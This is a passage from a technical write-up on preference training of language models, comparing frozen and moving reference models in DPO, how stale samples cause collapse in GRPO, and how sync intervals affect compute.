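Now suppose the trainer solves each round fully and then copies the result into the reference. The first round ends at $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0 e^{r/\beta}$. The second has $\pi_1$ as its reference, so it ends at $\pi_2 \propto \pi_1 e^{r/\beta}$, which is $\pi_0 e^{2r/\beta}$. After $K$ rounds,

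$$\pi_K \propto \pi_0\, e^{K r/\beta} = \pi_0\, e^{r/(\beta/K)}$$

A single round with a frozen reference would give the same policy if $\beta$ were $K$ times smaller, so ten rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ give the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.01$. If one response has a reward 0.1 higher than another, one round at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies its odds against the other by 2.7, and ten rounds multiply them by about 22,000.

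In the two-response example of the last section, the starting model wrote A 1% of the time and the ideal policy wrote it 50% of the time. With a frozen reference, A's target share stays at 50% in every round. With a moving reference, A's share is 50% after the first round, 99% after the second and 99.99% after the third, although 39% of people still prefer B.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* and show that after $K$ solved rounds, the expected reward falls short of the maximum by at most $\beta \ln C / K$. Here $C$ is the average number of responses the starting model must write to produce one with the maximum reward. If $C = 100$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.46 after one round and 0.046 after ten.

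Refreshing the reference can only make a response more likely if the starting model can already write it. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026), which analyses a related method for tasks with a verifier, notes that its guarantee is empty if the starting model never writes a useful response. Refreshing helps when useful responses are rare but not absent.

### Rounds that end early

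When the reference moves with the sampling model, $s$ changes both the age of the samples and the strength of the anchor. A run with $s = 10$ has ten times as many resets as an equally long run with $s = 100$. If the trainer fully solved every round, the final policy at $s = 10$ would correspond to a $\beta$ ten times smaller than at $s = 100$. A sweep over $s$ in these runs therefore doesn't isolate the effect of fresh samples.

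Real rounds are much too short for the formula to hold exactly. Huang and colleagues prove that the result still holds with small errors, but for ten rounds and a starting model that writes a best response half the time, each round must end within a KL divergence of about 0.00002 from its exact solution. Ten gradient steps at a learning rate of one millionth are unlikely to get that close.

The labels in these runs don't fit the formula either, because the verifier and the reward model never prefer the lower-scoring response. The DPO loss on a pair therefore keeps falling as the policy separates the two responses, so a round has no finite solution with either kind of reference. The choice of reference affects how fast the policy separates them. With a frozen reference, the weight on the pair shrinks as the gap grows, whereas each reset returns the weight to 0.5.

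To see how much this matters, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and each update widens the gap between the two log-ratios by a constant times the pair's weight. The table gives the total gap after 1,000 updates, measured from the starting model, for two invented step sizes.

| Reference refreshed | Gap if the first update adds 0.1 | Gap if the first update adds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 29 | 53 |
| Every 100 updates | 79 | 290 |
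| Every 10 updates | 98 | 810 |
| Every update | 100 | 1,000 |

With small steps, all three refreshed runs move about equally far, because the weight barely falls between resets. The sweep from $s = 1$ to $s = 100$ is then a nearly fair test of freshness. The comparison with the offline run is not, because only the offline run has a lasting anchor. With large steps, the anchor also differs greatly among the refreshed runs. Real training is more complicated, partly because Adam rescales the gradients.

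The mathematics runs used a low learning rate, which suggests that they are closer to the first column and that their plateau is fairly good evidence about sample age. The online gain still includes the effect of releasing the anchor. The BPO runs of Xu and colleagues used a much higher learning rate and also moved the reference at each phase, so some of the improvement with more phases may come from a weaker anchor.

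At $s = 1$, the reference and the policy are identical whenever the trainer computes the loss. Every pair then has a weight of 0.5, the loss has no term involving the starting model, and $\beta$ only scales the gradient. Only the learning rate and the number of updates limit how far the policy can drift.

### Fresh samples with two kinds of reference

Xu and colleagues make the clearest comparison. They argue that online training should stay close to the model that generated the samples. Their BPO loss is an ordinary preference loss with the sampling model in place of the reference model. They tested it with DPO, IPO and SLiC. The table gives the win rate against human reference texts, averaged over summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness.

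| Loss | Offline | On-policy, frozen reference | On-policy, moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.2 | 88.3 | 93.6 |
| IPO | 80.1 | 90.9 | 93.7 |
| SLiC | 82.6 | 89.3 | 92.8 |

The samples are equally fresh in the last two columns, so the difference between the columns comes from the reference. For DPO, the moving reference added 5.3 points, compared with 11.1 points from fresh samples under a frozen reference. Both gains vary by task. On the TL;DR summaries, fresh samples added 5.2 points and the moving reference another 12.3. On harmlessness, where fresh samples helped most, the moving reference added only 0.8.

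The experiment can't show why the moving reference helped. All the runs used $\beta = 0.1$, so moving the reference also let the trained model move further from the starting model. A frozen-reference run with a smaller $\beta$ would have tested whether that alone was enough to produce the improvement.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the gain came from having a better reference. They trained a model with on-policy BPO until it won 91.5% of its TL;DR comparisons, then used it as the frozen reference for on-policy DPO. The new run was still clearly worse than BPO on both TL;DR and Helpfulness. They conclude that the reference's closeness to the sampling model matters more than its quality. But in theory, DPO's exact solution with that reference should score at least as well as the reference. Since the run ended well below BPO, it probably didn't reach that solution, which is another sign that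 the formula for solved rounds describes these short runs poorly.

Moving the reference at every update also made training unstable. With a single set of LoRA adapter weights, on-policy BPO deteriorated early in the run. Xu and colleagues solved this by training five sets and merging them into one for inference, which adds no overhead at that stage. The baselines also used five sets, so the comparison above is fair. Online DPO with a frozen reference improved with more adapters too.

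They also tried a smoother update, in which the reference was a running average of the policy's parameters. When each update gave the newest policy a weight between 0.0001 and 0.05, training with a single adapter still broke down within about 40 updates. Smaller weights gave almost the same result as a frozen reference.

The ensemble isn't always necessary. Lanchantin and colleagues criticise the BPO study for relying on it and for not testing any tasks with a verifier. In their own mathematics runs, they simply copied the current policy into the reference, even at $s = 1$, and training succeeded.

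### Fixed samples with a moving reference

The BPO experiments don't combine old samples with a moving reference. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) tests this combination with trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), which trains on a fixed dataset and updates the reference in one of two ways. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every $\tau$ policy updates. A soft update, made after every policy update, sets the reference's parameters to a weighted average, with weight $\alpha$ on the policy's parameters and $1-\alpha$ on the old reference's.

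They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 base model on conversations and then trained it on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, for about 480 updates. The table shows the model's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate for different values of $\tau$. The number of resets follows from the dataset and batch sizes.

| Reference refreshed | Resets in the run | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
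| Never (ordinary DPO) | 0 | 18.2 |
| Every 256 updates | 1 | 20.3 |
| Every 128 updates | 3 | 21.7 |
| Every 64 updates | 7 | 24.3 |
| Every 32 updates | 14 | 27.7 |
| Every 16 updates | 29 | 26.4 |

No samples changed in these runs, yet the score rose by up to 9.5 points. On the same benchmark, online training gained about 30 points in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, so updating the reference model is no substitute for new samples. But 9.5 points is a large effect, and researchers who changed both at once could easily attribute it to the new samples. Hard updates made DPO training only about 3% longer.

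Updating the reference model helped less when the policy trained on its own responses. Llama-3-Instruct wrote eight answers per prompt, a ranking model chose the best and worst, and DPO on those pairs with a fixed reference scored 40.3 on AlpacaEval 2. Hard updates raised this to 42.8 and soft updates to 43.5. On Arena-Hard, hard updates made almost no difference (32.4 against 32.6) and soft updates added two points. This set-up is closer to the first interval of a semi-online run, so the smaller gain is probably the more relevant one.

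Frequent resets can also hurt. In a test on Anthropic's dialogue data with Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model, a GPT-4 judge preferred ordinary DPO in 51.0% of comparisons and TR-DPO in 29.6% when the reset interval was $\tau = 64$, with the rest tied. At $\tau = 512$, it preferred TR-DPO in 41.8% and DPO in 34.2%. On Llama-3, intervals under 16 and soft updates with $\alpha = 0.9$ made training unstable.

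*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports another comparison that favours a moving reference, from a method called M-DPO. But the best value of $\tau$ here was 32 in one case and at least 512 in another, so a developer can't assume that an interval from one model and dataset will suit another.

### Would a smaller β do the same?

If resets only divide $\beta$ by the number of rounds, a developer could keep the reference frozen and choose a smaller $\beta$ from the start. On the dialogue task, Gorbatovski and colleagues reset the reference every $\tau = 512$ updates, so their run of about 1,260 updates had two resets and three rounds. The formula predicts that three rounds at $\beta = 0.03$ should end where one round at $\beta = 0.01$ does. TR-DPO at 0.03 and ordinary DPO at 0.01 did end equally far from the starting model in KL divergence. This may be partly luck, since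 soft updates at 0.03 also ended at that distance, and they have no separate rounds.

However, at the same distance from the start, GPT-4 rated the TR-DPO model higher on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness, and that model assigned more probability to both the chosen and the rejected responses. A policy's quality seems to depend on the path training took as well as on its distance from the start.

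Gorbatovski and colleagues explain this through the shape of the loss. As training separates the pairs, their weights shrink and the loss surface flattens. If the chosen responses have been losing probability until then, the flattened loss is unlikely to reverse the decline, and the lost probability moves to text outside the dataset. Resetting the reference model restores the weights and the curvature. In a toy problem with nine possible sequences, they likewise found that ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the training pair, while TR-DPO moved it away from them.

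Policy-gradient methods have a related problem, which Huang and colleagues call coverage collapse. They construct a case where the starting model writes a best response at least one time in six. Plain policy-gradient training then makes that response exponentially rare, even though the average reward keeps rising. The update to each response is proportional to its probability, so a common, decent response can gain probability faster than a rarer, better one. A KL penalty towards the frozen starting model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty must be weak to allow a near-optimal policy, and a weak penalty counteracts the decline only after the best response has almost vanished. If the reference model is reset each round, the penalty can be strong in every round and the policy can still reach the optimum over many rounds.

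This result doesn't carry over directly to DPO. In the simplified setting of Kim and colleagues, DPO's loss on a batch of pairs has no separate local minima where the trainer could get stuck, so the trainer can find the lowest point even with a frozen reference. The nearest method that Huang and colleagues analyse is a variant of Rebel, which fits the difference between two log-ratios to the difference between two rewards. They prove that it works efficiently with a moving reference, but they don't show that it would fail with a frozen one. One variant of their PPO-like algorithm also draws fresh samples at every step while keeping the reference fixed for a whole round, so a developer doesn't have to refresh both on the same schedule.

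Lanchantin and colleagues report mixed results. In their mathematics runs at $\beta = 0.1$, online DPO without reference refreshes was prone to a collapse in response length, and the reward on validation problems fell with it. Faster training made the collapse more likely. They attribute this to the model's responses forming two groups, one very short and one very long, with the short ones more often correct at the start. In unstable runs the model then drifts towards extremely short answers, while in stable runs it slowly learns to write longer ones.

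The derivation doesn't predict this collapse, because a frozen reference at the same $\beta$ is the tighter anchor and should prevent it. But DPO anchors only the difference between two log-ratios, so both can change a lot as long as their difference stays within bounds. The loss-surface explanation might also apply to this collapse, but nobody has tested that.

The chat runs had a frozen reference but a $\beta$ of 0.01, which by the formula gives the same target as ten solved rounds at 0.1. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same settings for a combined run on mathematics and chat prompts. It came within 1.4 points of the moving-reference mathematics run on Math500, so mathematics training can succeed with a frozen reference. This is weaker evidence than a pure mathematics run would be, because the chat half used a reward model that favours longer answers, which may have kept the responses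 from shrinking.

### Errors that stay in the reference

A moving reference has a cost when the labels are wrong. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which trains an image-and-text model in stages of rising difficulty, gives the formula for a reward that changes from round to round:

$$\pi_K \propto \pi_0\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k\Big)$$

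The paper presents this as an advantage, because each stage builds on the ones before it. But the sum also keeps every mistake, so if the labeller overrates some kind of response in round three, the error remains in the exponent in round ten. With a frozen reference, the target contains only the latest round's reward, so better labels can replace bad ones.

*TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that resetting the reference to a policy distorted by noisy preferences carries the distortion into the next round's objective, where it can grow and make performance swing from round to round. A constant bias is the worst case. If a labeller always overrates one style by 0.1, then at $\beta = 0.1$ that style's odds would be multiplied by 2.7 with a frozen reference, and by 22,000 with a moving one after ten rounds solved to the optimum.

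*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) shows this kind of accumulation in practice. It ran repeated cycles of DPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct to test whether personality traits would grow stronger. Traits such as misanthropy grew when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's model, but not when each cycle restarted from the original model. In both versions, the reference was the model from which the cycle started, so the experiment can't separate the effect of changing the reference from the effect of changing the policy's starting point.

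A compromise is to anchor the policy to both models. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) studies an update whose exact solution is

$$\pi_{k+1} \propto \pi_0^{\eta\beta}\; \pi_k^{1-\eta\beta}\; e^{\eta P}$$

where $P$ is the probability that a response beats one from the current policy and $\eta$ is the step size. Each round starts mostly from the current policy but mixes in a little of the frozen reference. If a fixed reward $r$ took the place of $P$, the policy after $k$ rounds would be

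$$\pi_k \propto \pi_0\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1-(1-\eta\beta)^k}{\beta}\, r\Big)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, the multiplier on $r$ is 1 after the first round and 6.5 after the tenth, and it never exceeds 10, the value for a frozen reference. The policy therefore takes small steps that stay close to its reference, as it would with a moving reference, but it doesn't drift past the frozen target. The labeller's constant bias of 0.1 could then multiply a style's odds by at most 2.7, however many rounds training runs.

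## How old can the samples be before training suffers?

Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed their samples every 100 updates on mathematics without losing performance, but they found the same interval too unstable for chat. The number of updates since the last refresh is therefore a poor measure of staleness by itself. A better measure is how far the policy has moved, which also depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and the loss.

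### From updates to distance

Over a semi-online interval, staleness averages $(s-1)/2$, which is 3.5 updates at $s = 8$ and 15.5 at $s = 32$. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, write the gap between the policy's parameters $\theta$ and the sampling model's parameters $\phi$ as

$$\theta_t - \phi_t = \sum_{j=t-k}^{t-1} \eta\, u_j$$

where $k$ is the current staleness, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $u_j$ is the step that Adam computes at update $j$. Adam rescales gradients so that a parameter usually moves by no more than about $\eta$ per update. Thirty updates at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ can therefore move a parameter about as far as three updates at $10^{-6}$.

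The product $k\eta$ is only a rough upper limit on how far the policy moves. The policy moves that far if every step points in the same direction, but thirty steps in random directions end only about 5.5 step lengths from the start.

Old samples make the average GRPO update differ from the one that fresh samples would give. Song and colleagues prove that the size of this difference, the staleness bias, is at most $C k \eta$, where $k$ is the number of updates since the last refresh and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The constant $C$ depends on the model and the loss, and the proof assumes that both change smoothly as the parameters move. The bound grows linearly between refreshes and drops to zero at each one, so it averages $C\eta(s-1)/2$ when samples are refreshed every $s$ updates. The bias arises partly because the old model writes different responses from the current one, and partly because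 GRPO weights each response by comparing the current model with the old one.

The bound doesn't give the direction of the bias. A bias that pulls the policy back towards the sampling model does little harm, but one that pushes it further along its current path can build up. GRPO can produce the harmful kind because the version that Song and colleagues used divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the sampling model solved a problem 10% of the time and the current policy solves it 20% of the time. In a large group, the standard deviation is 0.3 for the sampling model and 0.4 for the current policy. Dividing by 0.3 makes the update a third larger than it should be, in the direction that already raised the success rate. On an easy problem where the success rate has risen from 80% to 90%, the update is instead a quarter too small.

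Song and colleagues derive this effect for one part of the loss alone, and show that it vanishes in groups of two or three responses. GRPO's clipping works against the effect, and they didn't measure which is stronger in a real run.

### A longer interval needs a lower learning rate

In the main experiment, Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with ordinary GRPO on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. Each update used eight responses to each of 256 problems. They combined three sync intervals with four constant learning rates and counted a run as collapsed when its average training reward suddenly fell sharply. The table shows the update at which each run collapsed, and every entry was the same for both models.

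| Learning rate | $s = 8$ | $s = 16$ | $s = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| $10^{-7}$ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product $s\eta$, which was at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ in the three stable runs and at least $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ in the nine that collapsed. In a follow-up at $s = 32$, the 3B model stayed stable for about 1,400 updates at each of four lower learning rates. The highest of these, $8 \times 10^{-8}$, gives a product of $2.56 \times 10^{-6}$, so the boundary in this set-up lies between $2.56 \times 10^{-6}$ and $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$. If the boundary is the same product for every interval, the largest stable learning rate is proportional to $1/s$.

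The data fit this rule but don't confirm it. The largest stable learning rate is between $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ at $s = 8$, and between $8 \times 10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ at $s = 32$. Making the interval four times longer therefore reduced the largest stable learning rate by a factor of between 2 and 6. The sweep also has no run at $s = 1$, so it doesn't show whether a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which failed at every interval tested, would have worked with fresh samples.

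Song and colleagues explain the boundary as a feedback loop. When the policy drifts in some direction, the stale samples produce a bias that pushes it further that way. If the bias is small compared with the random noise in the gradient, the drift dies out over the next few intervals. If it is large enough, the drift in each interval produces the bias that sustains the drift in the next. Since the size of the bias grows with average staleness times the learning rate, the boundary is at

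$$\eta_{\max} \approx \frac{2c_1}{s-1}$$

where the runs at $s = 32$ put $c_1$ between $1.24 \times 10^{-6}$ and $1.55 \times 10^{-6}$. This explanation assumes that the bias does reinforce the drift and that the direction of drift persists across refreshes. The experiments tracked rewards and gradients but not the distance or direction of the policy's movement, so they don't confirm the mechanism.

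### Why a slower run may only fail later

Among the runs that collapsed, the refresh interval $s$ did not affect when they failed. Each one failed when the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates reached about $c_2 = 3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and $s = 32$, the policy made 32 updates on the starting model's responses, and the first refreshed sampling model was already broken. At $s = 8$, the sampling model was refreshed three times before the policy failed at the same point.

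The proposed reason is that Adam limits the speed of the drift. Once the drift sustains itself, the policy covers a roughly constant distance per unit of learning rate, however strong the stale push is. If training fails at a certain distance from the starting model, it fails after a certain total of learning rate:

$$t_{\text{collapse}} \approx \frac{c_2}{\eta}$$

The matching numbers make the constant look more exact than it is. Song and colleagues detected a collapse only when the sampling model changed, so every recorded time is a multiple of $s$. The true total could therefore be anywhere from $2.88 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. Three repeats with different random seeds at $s = 32$ all collapsed at the same recorded times.

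A developer who sees a collapse will usually lower the learning rate. At $s = 32$, cutting it from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ postpones the collapse from update 32 to update 320. The slower run would therefore look healthy in a test of 300 updates, but its learning rate summed over updates is no higher at collapse than the faster run's. A slightly lower rate of $8 \times 10^{-8}$ takes the run below the stability boundary. If it were still unstable, it should have collapsed at about update 400, but it was still improving at update 1,400.

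The gradients give little advance warning of collapse. Song and colleagues tracked the cosine between the gradients of successive updates, which is near 1 when the gradients point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. In the run that collapsed at update 320, the cosine fell to about 0.05, as in a stable run, and rose again only shortly before the reward dropped.

Qwen3-8B, tested only at $s = 16$ and on different training problems, also collapsed after a number of updates inversely proportional to the learning rate (64, 128 and 320 updates). The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates before collapse was $6.4 \times 10^{-5}$, twice the figure for the Llama models. At a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the model was still stable after about 800 updates, although the same pattern would have led to collapse at 640.

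### A worked calibration

Suppose a team wants to train the 3B Llama model in the same set-up for 1,500 updates, with a refresh every 64. The highest product of learning rate and refresh interval that stayed stable was $2.56 \times 10^{-6}$, so the team should start with a learning rate of $2.56 \times 10^{-6} / 64 = 4 \times 10^{-8}$. If this setting is unstable, the collapse should come at about update $3.2 \times 10^{-5} / (4 \times 10^{-8}) = 800$. A trial run therefore has to go well beyond 800 updates to test whether the setting is stable, and the full 1,500 would be enough.

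With a learning rate of $6 \times 10^{-8}$ instead, the product would be $3.84 \times 10^{-6}$, above the boundary. The policy would fail at around update 530, so a trial of 400 updates would end before the failure.

At $s = 16$, the same rule allows a learning rate of $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$, so the run with $s = 64$ needs four times as many updates to accumulate the same total learning rate. An interval of 64 is also twice the longest that Song and colleagues tested, so the calculation is only a starting point for a trial.

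### Slower learning without a collapse

Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, studied milder staleness. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a policy-gradient method much like GRPO, using only samples with staleness of at most $k$. Larger values of $k$ slowed learning in the first 400 updates, most clearly at $k = 8$, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, showed a similar delay. They report learning curves but no table of scores, so the size of the loss is hard to judge.

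Li and colleagues report slower learning but no collapse at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. At the same rate, Song and colleagues' Qwen3-8B run collapsed at update 64 with an average staleness of 7.5. Batch size is one likely reason for the difference. Li and colleagues used 144 responses per update and Song and colleagues used 2,048. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, and in the feedback model more noise raises the boundary. But the two set-ups also differ in clipping, warm-up and the KL penalty. A team can't apply constants measured on one training system to another.

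In fully asynchronous training, staleness also varies from one response to the next. Li and colleagues divide it into the part that builds up while the model writes a response and the part that builds up while the finished response waits for the trainer. Suppose version 10 of the policy writes the first half of a response and version 12 writes the second half. The trainer is at version 13 when the response is finished and at version 18 when it uses the response. At completion, half the tokens are three versions old and half are one version old, for an average of 2. Waiting adds 5, for a total of 7.

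If finished responses pile up faster than the trainer can use them, discarding some reduces the waiting. Discarding the stalest tends to remove hard problems, because their long answers take the most time to write. Li and colleagues therefore check how much the updated policy's token probabilities differ from the recorded ones on the part of a response already written. If the difference is small, they give the writing time less weight in the staleness score.

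Without any filter, the asynchronous run averaged 36.3% on six sets of competition problems, compared with 41.1% for a synchronous run. Filtering by version count alone gave 39.2%, and filtering by the adjusted score gave 41.3%. The gap between the two filters is only about two points and might not appear in a repeat run, but the same gap appeared when a smaller model solved problems with a code tool. Comparing probabilities takes some extra computation, but it measures the quantity of interest more closely than counting versions.

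### Keeping old samples useful

Old samples can also hurt training because the loss handles them badly. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies versions of GRPO that apply one importance ratio to a whole response. This ratio corrects for staleness exactly on average, but it can become enormous over many tokens. If the policy has made each token of a 1,000-token response 1% more likely, the ratio for the response is about 21,000, and that response dominates the batch.

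The trainer therefore has to limit the ratios, which undoes part of the correction. In the convergence analysis by He and colleagues, staleness does its damage through this limit. With a fixed limit and ignoring constants, they prove that after $N$ updates

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J(\theta_n)\|^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\eta N} + \eta + \eta^4\, \overline{\tau^4}$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $\overline{\tau^4}$ is the average fourth power of the samples' staleness. The left side is small when the policy spends most of the run near points where no small change would raise the reward. The term $1/(\eta N)$ reflects the distance still to cover, and $\eta$ reflects the noise in the updates. The last term comes from staleness. Doubling every sample's age multiplies it by 16, and halving the learning rate cancels the increase. The distance $\eta\tau$ therefore appears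 here too, by a different route from the one Song and colleagues took.

The bound also implies that training converges as fast with old samples as with fresh ones if every sample has the same age, this age grows no faster than $N^{3/8}$, and the developer adjusts the limit on the ratios to suit it. For 10,000 updates, $N^{3/8}$ is about 32, although the unknown constants could change the allowable age a great deal.

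He and colleagues then look for the limit that does the least damage. An earlier method, TIC-GRPO, drops every response whose ratio is over a threshold. Their own method, group-mass capping, compares the threshold with the group's average ratio and, when the average is too high, scales down all of the group's ratios by the same factor. In a group with ratios of 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 2.0 and a threshold of 1.28, TIC-GRPO drops the last response, which carries 45% of the group's total weight. The average is 1.1, so group-mass capping changes nothing. If the last ratio were 4.0, the average would be 1.6 and group-mass capping would multiply all four ratios by 0.8.

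In one test of sample age, each batch was held back for a fixed number of updates before Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on it. With no delay, group-mass capping, TIC-GRPO and ordinary GRPO did about equally well on Math500. When every sample was 128 updates old, their accuracies after 800 updates were 59.0%, 55.4% and 35.3%, respectively. The responses were equally old in all three runs, so much of GRPO's drop in accuracy at that age comes from how it weights the responses, not from a lack of information in them. The comparison with zero delay is less clean because the zero-delay runs used larger batches and made four updates on each.

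In a second experiment, the delay depended on response length, as it would in a real asynchronous system. The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Average staleness | GRPO | TIC-GRPO | Group-mass capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | about 160 | 21.6 | 37.8 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | about 140 | 28.0 | 51.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | about 140 | 36.1 | 58.0 | 59.6 |

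Group-mass capping did best at every model size, though its lead over TIC-GRPO shrank to 1.6 points on the largest model. There were no matching runs with fresh samples, so these results don't show how much staleness still lowers accuracy after the correction. They agree with the results of Liu and colleagues, who matched the online run with GRPO at an interval of 64 by bounding each token's ratio.

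### Why 100 updates worked for mathematics and not for chat

Lanchantin and colleagues report that $s = 100$ was too unstable, but they limit this remark to their chat settings. Those settings differ from their mathematics settings in almost every respect except the learning rate.

| Setting | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Adam epsilon | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
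| Gradient clip | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Reference model | Refreshed with the samples | Frozen |
| Prompts per batch | 64, about half of them skipped | 32 |
| Different prompts | about 257,000 | 1,000 |
| Updates per pass | about 4,000 | 32 |

The learning rates are equal, but the policy can move much further per update in chat than in mathematics, because the larger epsilon in mathematics shortens Adam's steps when gradients are small. In mathematics, the trainer shrinks any gradient with a total length above 1.0 (assuming that the clip applies to the whole gradient, as is usual). Spread over eight billion parameters, a length of 1.0 is about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ per parameter. Dividing this by the epsilon of $10^{-4}$ shows that a typical parameter can move by at most 11% of the learning rate per update. In chat, the tighter clip limits the gradient to about $1.1 \times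 10^{-6}$ per parameter, but that is still about a hundred times the epsilon, so a typical parameter can move by almost the full learning rate.

By this estimate, 10 chat updates could move the policy as far as about 90 mathematics updates, and 100 chat updates as far as about 900. These are upper limits, and Lanchantin and colleagues don't report how far either policy moved. They report that a larger epsilon slowed learning, as shorter steps would. For the combined run on chat and mathematics, they raised epsilon to $10^{-5}$ and kept the clip at 0.1, which again gives a limit of 11%. That run was fully online, so it doesn't show whether raising epsilon would have made a longer interval work.

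The loss also restrains the policy less in chat. The frozen reference doesn't keep the policy close to the latest sampling model, and the smaller $\beta$ weakens the restraint further. When the two log-ratios differ by 10, a pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27 at $\beta = 0.1$, but only to 0.475 at $\beta = 0.01$.

Finally, the chat runs repeat their prompts much sooner than the mathematics runs. At $s = 100$, the policy trains on each chat prompt about three times before the next refresh, while mathematics problems hardly ever repeat in that interval. The responses to a repeated prompt are new, but the same model writes them and the same reward model scores them, so the preferred and rejected responses probably differ in similar ways each time. The instability in the chat run could therefore come from old samples, repeated prompts or both. Using at least 3,200 different prompts would separate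 the two causes, because no prompt would repeat within an interval.

The offline run is evidence that sample age alone isn't to blame. It used the same chat settings, and its samples were 1,499 updates old by the end, yet its model beat the starting one on both benchmarks. However, the reported scores come from the best checkpoint, and the run may have gotten worse after that.

### What should carry over to DPO

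None of the three 2026 studies varies staleness in DPO, so applying their results to DPO is an inference. The relation between staleness and distance should hold for any loss, because it comes from the optimizer. Doubling the learning rate in a semi-online DPO run effectively makes the samples age twice as fast. Changing Adam's epsilon or the gradient clip can have a similar effect.

The variance problem that group-mass capping addresses shouldn't arise in DPO, because its loss has no importance ratio that multiplies the update. When the reference model is the sampling model, the same ratio of probabilities appears inside the loss, but it can only move the pair's weight between 0 and 1. If the chosen response becomes 21,000 times likelier, its log-ratio is about 10. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no change in the rejected response's probability, the pair gets a weight of 0.27, whereas GRPO without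 a limit on the ratio would multiply the response's update by 21,000.

In the simplified theory of Kim and colleagues, old samples only make DPO's solution harder to estimate, whereas in GRPO they can also bias the update. This is a reason to expect DPO to tolerate old samples better than GRPO, although real DPO runs don't fit the theory exactly and an old set may lack the pairs that matter to the current policy.

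The mathematics results support the same conclusion. The run with $s = 100$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ matched the online one, although its product $s\eta$ is $10^{-4}$, more than 30 times the GRPO boundary for the Llama-3.2 models. Even if each step is only 11% of the learning rate, the product is still more than three times the boundary. The batch size, model and data also differ, so the difference can't be attributed to DPO alone.

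Both scaling laws need testing before anyone relies on them for DPO. The $1/s$ rule depends on a stale bias that reinforces itself, and DPO lacks the division by the spread of rewards that produces this bias. The weight on each pair also falls within an interval, which slows the policy's drift. But this effect is weak at $\beta = 0.01$, and a reward model that scores longer answers higher would keep pushing the policy in one direction. In a chat run with these settings, collapse might therefore come sooner at higher learning rates, as it does in GRPO. Sweeping $s$ and the learning rate with $\beta$ and epsilon fixed would test this.

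The advice about trial runs applies to DPO whether or not the constants do. A developer who lengthens the refresh interval and lowers the learning rate to compensate should run the trial for as long as the intended training, because a setting that fails slowly can look stable in a short trial. Filtering samples by age would also remove hard problems from a DPO run in an asynchronous system, because the filter acts before the trainer computes any loss.

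## How much computing does refreshing less often save?

A longer sync interval makes the samples older, but Lanchantin and colleagues justify it on grounds of efficiency, since the sampling model can generate a whole interval's responses in parallel with training. They expect the speed-up to grow with $s$ and to matter most for large models, whose responses take more computing to generate. However, they don't report how long any of their runs took. They also used the same 32 graphics processors (GPUs) for training and 8 for inference at every interval (16 for inference when they combined mathematics and chat), so their runs don't show how many GPUs a longer interval would free.

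### What the interval changes

A longer interval between refreshes doesn't reduce the number of tokens generated. Suppose the sampling model writes eight responses to each of the 64 problems in a mathematics batch. A hundred updates then take 51,200 responses, and the verifier has to check them all, whether the sampling model changes a hundred times or once. About half the problems yield no pair and the rest yield one each, so only about 64 of every 512 responses are used in the loss.

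The refresh interval changes how often the trainer has to copy its weights to the sampling model. It can also change how long the machines stand idle, which usually wastes more time than the copying. Software built for training is slow at generating text. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Asynchronous RLHF* that a popular training library took about 60 seconds on four GPUs to write 1,024 responses, while vLLM, a library built for generation, took 11.5 seconds on one. Teams therefore often give the sampling model its own GPUs. In strict online training, those GPUs wait while the trainer computes the update, and the training GPUs wait while the sampling model writes the next batch.

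With human labellers, the refresh interval also sets the number of labelling rounds, and more GPUs can't shorten the time needed to organise them. If each round took a day to organise, the 600-update summarisation run of Xu and colleagues would be delayed by two days with two rounds and by more than a year and a half with 600.

### A model of the running time

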